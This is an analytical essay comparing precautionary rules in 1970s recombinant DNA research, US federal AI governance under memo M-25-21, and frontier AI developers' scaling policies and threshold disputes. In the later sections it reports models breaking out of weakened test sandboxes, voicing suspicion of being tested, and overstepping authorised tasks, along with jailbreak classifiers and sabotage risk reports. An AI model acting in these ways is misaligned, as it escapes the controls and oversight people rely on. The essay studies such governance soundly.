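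| January 1979 | A revision lowered many of the requirements and exempted some experiments |
| January 1980 | NIH moved most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* to the lowest level of containment |
| April 1982 | NIH relaxed the guidelines again but rejected a proposal to make them voluntary |

The Asilomar participants matched the precautions to their best guess about the danger of each kind of experiment. The 1976 guidelines turned this into two scales. One covered the laboratory, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good habits, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. The other measured how poorly the bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. Bacteria could reach its middle level only if no more than one cell in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA in natural conditions.

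Scientists could test that standard far more easily than anyone can test a similar standard for AI. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million trials without a failure, and less than a millilitre of dense bacterial culture contains that many cells. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, still needed more than a year to breed a strain that was weak enough. NIH approved it in December 1976.

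The rules were strictest for DNA from species close to humans. A scientist who inserted random fragments of primate DNA into *E. coli* needed either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with more thoroughly tested bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert travelled to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene. Its competitors, including scientists from the young company Genentech, faced lighter restrictions because they built the gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells. Bacteria would have made the same hormone with either gene, so the rule was partly sorting experiments by where the DNA came from.

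### The evidence for relaxing the guidelines

NIH had several kinds of evidence by the time it relaxed the rules. Volunteers in Britain had swallowed the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which usually disappeared from their guts within days. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that inserting DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. That year, scientists also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions, which bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium with a random piece of animal DNA would seldom make a working animal protein.

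NIH then tested one of the original fears. Its scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The experiment was a sensible choice because mice are so sensitive to polyoma that even a small danger had a fair chance of showing up.

Critics attacked the guidelines from both sides. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard it as a mistake and thought the rules delayed useful science to guard against imaginary hazards. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the rules were far too weak, because nobody can recall a new form of life after it escapes. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the more heavily contained experiments in July 1976. It let them resume the following February, with extra conditions, after a panel of residents spent months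 questioning scientists.

The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?* (1986) that NIH relaxed its rules based on narrower evidence than supporters claimed. The specialists at the Falmouth workshop had mostly discussed epidemics, and said much less about whether K-12 could pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria or make a single laboratory worker ill. Her criticism of how people used the workshop is fair, but it is weaker against the policy as a whole, because NIH relaxed the rules in stages and moved fastest on K-12, the organism it knew most about.

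The initial rules look too strict now, but we have the results of experiments that nobody had done in 1975. The more useful lesson is that NIH could revise its guidelines and paid for research that might justify revising them. It also gradually let local committees decide cases that had once gone to Washington. Under later versions of the guidelines, a scientist can register an unlisted experiment with the local biosafety committee and start it at the lowest level of containment before the committee reviews it. This is the lightest treatment short of exemption, whereas an unlisted procedure on human volunteers goes to the full board. NIH could justify the lighter default because by then it had listed the experiments that worried people.

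### Memo M-25-21 and high-impact AI

US government agencies now sort their own uses of AI under memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety, or certain other interests. The agency must then test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, get a review from someone in the agency who did not help develop it, monitor it, and offer people a human review or an appeal where appropriate.

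The memo presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 categories, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and hiring federal staff. Much of this overlaps with the EU's list of high-risk uses. An agency official can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact by sending written documentation to the agency's chief AI officer, who doesn't have to agree but can reverse the finding at any time. Large agencies must also have a governance board chaired at deputy secretary level, but the memo doesn't require the board to vote on individual uses.

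Waivers are harder to get. Only the chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard, and the officer can't delegate the decision. The officer has to conclude in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of their findings that listed uses aren't high-impact.

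If a high-impact use doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must safely stop it. OMB gave agencies a year to comply, until 3 April 2026. Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, if people can opt out where possible, and if the agency applies the safeguards where practicable.

The presumption's wording is flawed because it covers AI in the 15 categories only if the output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is also the hardest part of the definition of high-impact AI. An official therefore has to answer the difficult question before the presumption applies. Suppose software gives each benefit claim a fraud score, and a clerk reads the score along with the file. If the official thinks the clerk reaches their own decision, the presumption arguably doesn't cover the software.

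OMB's separate *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they aren't sure whether to report a use of AI. The memo has no matching instruction for agencies that aren't sure whether a use is high-impact.

### What the inventories show

The federal government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies classed 445 of the uses, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. The share was 16.5 per cent the year before, under the Biden administration's broader test of whether AI "significantly influenced" an outcome.

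Agencies found that another 110 uses, though presumed high-impact, did not meet the definition, about one for every four they classed as high-impact. Many relied on the test of whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, the Brookings fellow Valerie Wirtschafter said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many trivial uses, because AI now plays some part in much office work.

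Most of the riskier uses that researchers could track stayed in the higher-risk category after the test changed. Brookings matched 207 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and 175 of them were labeled high-impact in 2025. The other 32 lost their higher-risk status, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses. Eight uses were labeled high-risk for the first time.

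Labelling a use high-impact has not guaranteed that the required safeguards are in place. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Some of these gaps may be due to poor paperwork, and the count came out within two weeks of the compliance deadline. Even so, outsiders have little reason to believe that an agency ran a test it can't document.

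As the deadline passed, some agencies stopped using systems and others reclassified them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Labor Department had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements, and the EPA did the same for a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since a records system sounds fairly harmless, but an agency that has run out of time can reclassify a system far more quickly than it can test one.

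Waivers have been very rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had already classed the tool as not high-impact, so the waived safeguard apparently wasn't required. One would expect few waivers when each needs a senior official, a report to OMB and an annual renewal, while a finding that the use isn't high-impact needs only a note.

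Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, have since found that the duty to stop is weak in practice. The tax service's inspector general examined five high-impact systems that help choose which cases to work on and found that two had no documented impact assessment. The service agreed to complete its assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). At the Small Business Administration, managers said a pilot to detect fraudulent pandemic loans was not high-impact, although the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The agency hadn't listed the pilot in its inventory, so nobody relying on the public record could have questioned the classification.

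### Hiring and "overly cautious" agencies

The memo was still in force in the autumn of 2026, but other agencies were changing how it worked. On 27 August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in recruitment, including summarising applications and helping to evaluate candidates, are generally not high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If he is right, agencies had the same habit as the ethics boards, and OPM's remedy resembles the 2018 change.

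OPM reasons that AI isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides from it. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that the use is high-impact if the official merely approves the AI's output. Agencies must still examine how each tool works in practice and document their finding.

The distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to check. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the AI recommends 30. A busy official carefully reads only those 30 applications, chooses one, and truthfully reports having reviewed the record. The AI has still decided the outcome for the other 370. Under OPM's test, this should count as high-impact, but an agency would discover that only by checking which files the official opened.

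Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job without triggering any safeguards. He also pointed out that a high-impact label doesn't stop an agency from using a tool. OPM made the same point in its memo. This weakens OPM's case for avoiding the label, because an agency that can keep the tool either way loses only the time the safeguards take.

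In September, the Department of Homeland Security went further and let its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its own AI directive, including bans on certain uses, after consulting other officials and documenting the reasons (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He noted that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The officer can't use them to override law or government-wide policy, so waiving M-25-21's safeguards still requires meeting that policy's stricter conditions. The department's bans on particular uses are less protected where no other law or policy supports them.

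### Written reasons as a way to set a default

When officials must give reasons for only one of two decisions, the other becomes the default, because an unsure official will tend to choose the option that needs no explanation. The Common Rule and M-25-21 both use this method, but they set opposite defaults.

| | Research ethics boards | Biosafety committees, under later NIH guidelines | Agencies under M-25-21 |
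|---|---|---|---|
| What one person can do alone | Approve a listed, minimal-risk study | Start an unlisted experiment after registering it | Find that a listed use isn't high-impact |
| What has to go higher | Any refusal, and any non-exempt study off the list | Work with dangerous microbes, which needs approval first | Any waiver of a safeguard |
| What needs written reasons | Giving a listed study more review, or refusing a study | No special reasons, but the scientist must describe the work | Giving a listed use less review |

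How well required paperwork discourages a choice depends on what else the official stands to gain or lose. An ethics reviewer who sends a doubtful study to the full board has to write a paragraph, but also shares the responsibility with everyone at the meeting. Many reviewers would accept that trade, so the 2018 wording may change their behaviour less than intended. An agency official who decides that a tool isn't high-impact has to write a page to say so. This is meant to discourage the decision, but writing a page is far less work than the months of testing it may save colleagues.

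Written reasons are more useful if somebody reads them. Ethics boards keep theirs for at least three years, and federal inspectors can ask to see them, but outsiders rarely see them. The health department has to re-evaluate its list of procedures at least every eight years, and it could use those records to learn which ones keep worrying reviewers. The published AI inventories have already been useful in this way. If agencies had not been required to give a reason, critics could not have seen that they kept citing the "principal basis" test.

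The company with the Monday deadline could combine these rules. Any one tester could send the model for further tests without justifying it. If a result was unclear, a senior person outside the sales team would have to give written reasons for releasing the model, and a second person with the power to block the release would have to read them before Monday.

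## How frontier AI developers act when they cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stricter safeguards for a model that reached a capability threshold, and also when inconclusive tests meant the company could not yet show that a model was sufficiently far below one. No law required this. OpenAI made similar decisions in the summer of 2025 without waiting for proof of danger. By the end of 2026, both companies had changed how they handled such cases, and Anthropic no longer promised to apply its strictest safeguards whenever it was in doubt.

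### Anthropic's rule in May 2025

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the ordinary level, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. One threshold for ASL-3 was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The process had four steps.

1. Anthropic ran a full set of tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or when six months of improvements in how people use models had accumulated.
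2. To keep the model at ASL-2, staff had to identify the likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try to bring out its full ability and forecast how much its results might improve before the next round.
3. The chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether the argument was good enough.
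4. If it wasn't, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. It would apply ASL-3 and check that the model didn't need the next level as well.

This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the lighter safeguards. The standard of proof was less clear, because Anthropic never put a number on "sufficiently far below". Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be a substantial period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company couldn't rule out that it was.

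If the stricter safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as switching to a weaker model for one subject. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It also had to stop training comparable models until its security was good enough. The rule was therefore mild unless Anthropic couldn't build the next set of safeguards, in which case it was very severe.

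### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, including acquiring a virus. Some outside experts who tested it reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These results were some evidence of danger, but Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. The company said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) only that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, though it did rule out the need for ASL-4. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the ASL-3 thresholds.

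Opus 4 was a fairly easy first case because Anthropic did not have to choose between following the rule and launching the model. After Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter protections even if it hadn't yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they became essential, and it wanted to start finding their faults.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic sorted uses into those it prohibited, those that were clearly fine, and those that might be fine but were relevant to weapons. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past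 a model's defences, because someone making a weapon would need help with many questions over a long period. It wasn't trying to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, monitored conversations after the fact, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To prevent theft of model weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are so large that copying them at the limited speed would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

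Anthropic said that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Nine months later it still didn't know whether it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's next policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but that even a well-funded randomised trial had not produced compelling evidence that it was high.

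By then Anthropic had more capable models, so the answer for Opus 4 mattered much less, but the safeguards stayed in place. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks and passed those requests to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A precaution a company calls provisional can easily become permanent when a more capable model arrives before anyone has cleared the last one.

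### OpenAI's decisions on biology

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classifies a model as High if the model could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and it then needs safeguards before release. It classifies a model as Critical if the model could open up new routes to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development as well.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. It made the same decision about GPT-5 in August, again without definitive evidence.

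Decisions like these are easier when safeguards are inexpensive and disrupt few users. Most customers never ask a question that a biology classifier would block, so it mainly affects biologists with legitimate questions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a dangerous system would do $1 billion of harm. If safeguards prevent half of that harm and cost $3 million, they are worth having whenever the probability of danger is above 0.6 per cent. After mixed test results, few developers could honestly claim that the probability is lower, so "we can't rule it out" is a reasonable trigger for safeguards.

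### Astra in August and September 2026

A similar doubt had larger consequences a year later, because it concerned OpenAI's Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for its Astra model, and it paused work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it found that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model with restrictions.

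Under the April 2025 framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Such a model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company used it, for instance if someone stole it or it escaped from a test. This is a good reason to restrict work inside the company while it is unknown whether a model is Critical.

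Nobody had settled the question about Opus 4 after nine months, whereas the doubt about Astra lasted 25 days and ended in a finding of danger. One reason may be that cyber abilities are easier to test than biological ones. Testers can see whether a model has broken into a computer, without waiting eight weeks for novices to grow cells.

OpenAI paused work when it was unsure whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and released the model once it was sure that it had. This can make sense because reaching a threshold leads to safeguards, and a company can release a dangerous model if the safeguards are strong enough. Knowing what a model can do also helps the company choose the right restrictions. The short gap before the release is more troubling, because outsiders had only two days between the finding and the launch to judge whether the restrictions matched the danger.

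Later that month OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did worse than the company wanted at staying within its authorised task. A company can limit who uses a capable model and what they may ask, but it is harder to contain a model that oversteps its instructions while doing ordinary work.

### Google DeepMind's early alerts

Google DeepMind deals with part of this problem by running tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of the "critical capability levels" defined in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to that level and how much risk it poses.

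In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google's alert for help with cyberattacks. Google still released the model, but it sped up its work on safeguards and said that a later version might reach the critical level within months. This approach gives a company time to prepare, which Anthropic also wanted when it used ASL-3 early. But an alert leads first to more assessment, whereas under Anthropic's 2025 rule, doubt was enough to require the stricter safeguards. An early alert also helps only if the tests can detect the ability, so a poor test may leave little margin of safety.

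### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, though it thought the old one had worked in some ways. The duty to meet ASL-3 had pushed the company to build good classifiers, which Anthropic said it had done at reasonable cost. Karnofsky thinks the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the old policy, because the work needed help from busy people in many departments. He is less sure that jailbreak resistance was worth all the effort.

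Anthropic's first complaint was about a "zone of ambiguity", in which models approached a threshold but the evidence on whether they had crossed it stayed mixed. Anthropic could still apply the safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it had little evidence to show governments and competitors. It had expected models to cross thresholds fairly clearly, which would have given it evidence that might lead others to act too.

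A company that acts because it can't rule out a danger doesn't need evidence of the danger, and may not have any worth publishing. A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify a biology classifier, but a government would want much more before slowing down a whole industry, especially one it sees as vital to economic growth. Karnofsky calls the gap between these two standards the "grey zone" and expected Anthropic to be in it for a long time. He thought a company that paused on its own during that time would mostly look like it was crying wolf.

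The second complaint was about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

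That argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models, though this doesn't make it wrong. It is strongest when rivals are close behind and would use the pause to catch up, as Karnofsky believes some would. It is weaker when a short pause would barely reduce the company's lead, or when a pause by a leading company would persuade others that the danger was real.

The third complaint was that the levels above ASL-3 would be very hard to meet, because they seemed to require protection against theft by foreign governments. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the expected requirements within about two years without pausing development or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

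The more a protection costs, the more likely a danger should be before a developer acts on it. If the protection in the earlier example required a $60 million pause instead of $3 million safeguards, it would be worthwhile only above a 12 per cent probability of danger, rather than 0.6 per cent. A developer might be unable to rule out a danger whether its probability is 1 per cent or 30 per cent, and Anthropic's rule treated both cases alike. The rule worked well with cheap safeguards but would have been hard to defend with very expensive ones.

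### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky also described a problem with the tests, which was that everyone at Anthropic knew the policy would require a pause or slowdown if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and that this could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

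Karnofsky was defending a policy he had spent a year pushing for, so he had a reason to make the old one look bad. But he was also admitting something embarrassing about his own employer, which makes his account more credible.

The presumption was meant to stop Anthropic from giving itself the benefit of the doubt. But the executives who decided whether there was any doubt also ran the company, which would be burdened if they found any. That limits what a strict default can do, because the people it restrains also decide when it applies.

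A decision from the same month shows how hard this is to judge from outside. The old policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

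On a strict reading of the May 2025 rule, this much doubt arguably should have triggered it. Anthropic instead published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models this capable. That report covered much of what the threshold would have required, so the practical difference may have been small. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. The decision may well have been correct, but a company under the pressure that Karnofsky described might have acted in much the same way.

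### What replaced the old rule

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold | It applies the next level of safeguards | It describes the evidence and the risk in a published report |
| Safeguards against simple biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 | At least as strong as ASL-3 |
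| Protection against theft by states | A requirement for Anthropic at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
| If adequate safeguards aren't available | Temporary measures, then withdrawal or a pause in training | No general duty to pause |

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments. Karnofsky hopes staff will be more honest in the Risk Reports because no single conclusion will automatically stop the company's work.

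Some duties to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if all of its rivals with such models can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both conditions require confidence about what other companies are doing in private, so they may rarely apply in practice.

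The company has since amended the policy several times. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report.

### Criticism and defence from GovAI

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess the change for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Their first reaction was rather negative. They think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the commitment to pause. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought heavy public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators, while a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic publishes a report concluding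 that the risk is too high but justifying the release anyway.

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse, without adopting anything like its new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest some easy commitments that the company could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of ability. They argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

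They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy's escape clause allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. In their view, Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other leading company provided in this structured way.

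Their defence is convincing about the pause, but it doesn't justify dropping the presumption for everything else. Anthropic could have kept it for less burdensome duties, such as outside review. The policy requires outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable and also redacts the Risk Report heavily. The company could have promised a review whenever it could not rule out that a model was highly capable. That would have taken some staff time and raised a few awkward questions, but it would have brought in outsiders when Anthropic's judgment was least certain.

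### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

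Biological risk also became harder to judge. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, saying it wanted to track the real danger better. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to ask whether it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and with a judgment this unclear, it might not have been able to.

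In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a stronger internal model, Model 2, which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was not slowing its development broadly. Readers can't tell how much greater a "low" risk is than a "very low" one.

The rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November was also "low". Anthropic had tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running a model safely. It had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier models to voice suspicion that it was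 in a test, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The evidence on novel weapons was mixed as well. Experts used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult biology projects, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Yet no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have counted as crossing it. That is a fair request, because without an answer, each model can be slightly better than the last without any of them ever being judged to have crossed the threshold.

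### The dispute over automated AI research

The sharpest disagreement in November was about whether Anthropic's models were speeding up AI research enough to cross another threshold. Under the February policy, a model crosses this threshold when Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April the company clarified that "progress" means progress in what AI can do, not its researchers' productivity.

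METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining test results, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

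A speed of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80 per cent of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would bring the speed to roughly 1.7. The same calculation for the two ends of the interval gives about 1.4 and 2.4, a range that includes the threshold of 2. The comparison isn't exact, because METR measured against the years just before October 2025. If progress in those years was already faster than the average since 2018, the figure on Anthropic's scale would be higher.

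METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and the policy, went further and said that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

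Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who accepted the company's other judgments about its risks, objected strongly to this one.

Anthropic had some reasons for its position. In August, it wrote that the previous model remained well below the level of its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. METR's estimate also draws on more powerful internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The threshold concerns what a particular model can do, so a fast pace of research at the company doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 caused it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report on where the company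 stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold, but much weaker reasons to believe that it is safely below it. The difference matters because Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, while under the current policy the threshold applies once the company determines that a model has reached it. An estimate of 1.7, with a range that includes 2, would probably have triggered the old rule but doesn't trigger the new one.

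The old rule would then have demanded security against theft by states, which Karnofsky thought would mean something like a pause. People who agree with him about pausing alone will think Anthropic changed its policy just in time, while those who disagree will think it removed a safeguard a few months before needing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. That fits the view that a slowdown has to be collective, but Anthropic's own pace had roughly doubled in the meantime.

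Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. Anthropic also gave METR this access without first declaring a model highly capable. But an assessment that depends on the company's goodwill is less secure than one that the policy guarantees in cases of doubt.

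### OpenAI's safety cases

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would use safety cases and review a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release to the public. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework already called for one before the general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level.

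Under a threshold, stricter rules normally apply only once somebody finds, or at least suspects, that a model is dangerous. A safety case instead requires the people who want to take the next step to show that the step is safe. If the tests are inconclusive, the model may still proceed as planned under a threshold, but a safety case that relies on those tests is incomplete.

A developer may be able to justify releasing a model even if it can't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a company wants to show that its model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that safeguards would stop a novice from getting it. If the laboratory results are unclear, the first argument fails, but the second may still succeed if skilled testers have spent months trying to get past the classifiers and failed. Anthropic released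 Opus 4 on roughly this basis, without determining whether the model had reached the capability threshold.

Reviewing each stage separately also makes sense because the dangers differ. A model in a research environment might escape or be stolen. Once staff use it, it can also damage the company's own code. Strangers can ask it for help with weapons only after its public release. A safety argument that suffices for a sealed test environment may therefore be useless for the next stage. Early reviews also cover a period when companies have often used models without safeguards.

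The people who write a safety case know which conclusion will let the project continue, so they face the same pressure that Karnofsky described and that Anthropic was trying to escape. Karnofsky prefers Risk Reports because they are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and don't have to establish that the company has met a standard. Anthropic and OpenAI thus moved in opposite directions in the same year. Anthropic's approach makes it easier to admit that a model is risky, but also easier to release it afterward. Under OpenAI's approach, reviewers have a reason to stop a model if the safety case falls short, which also gives its writers a reason to overstate their case.

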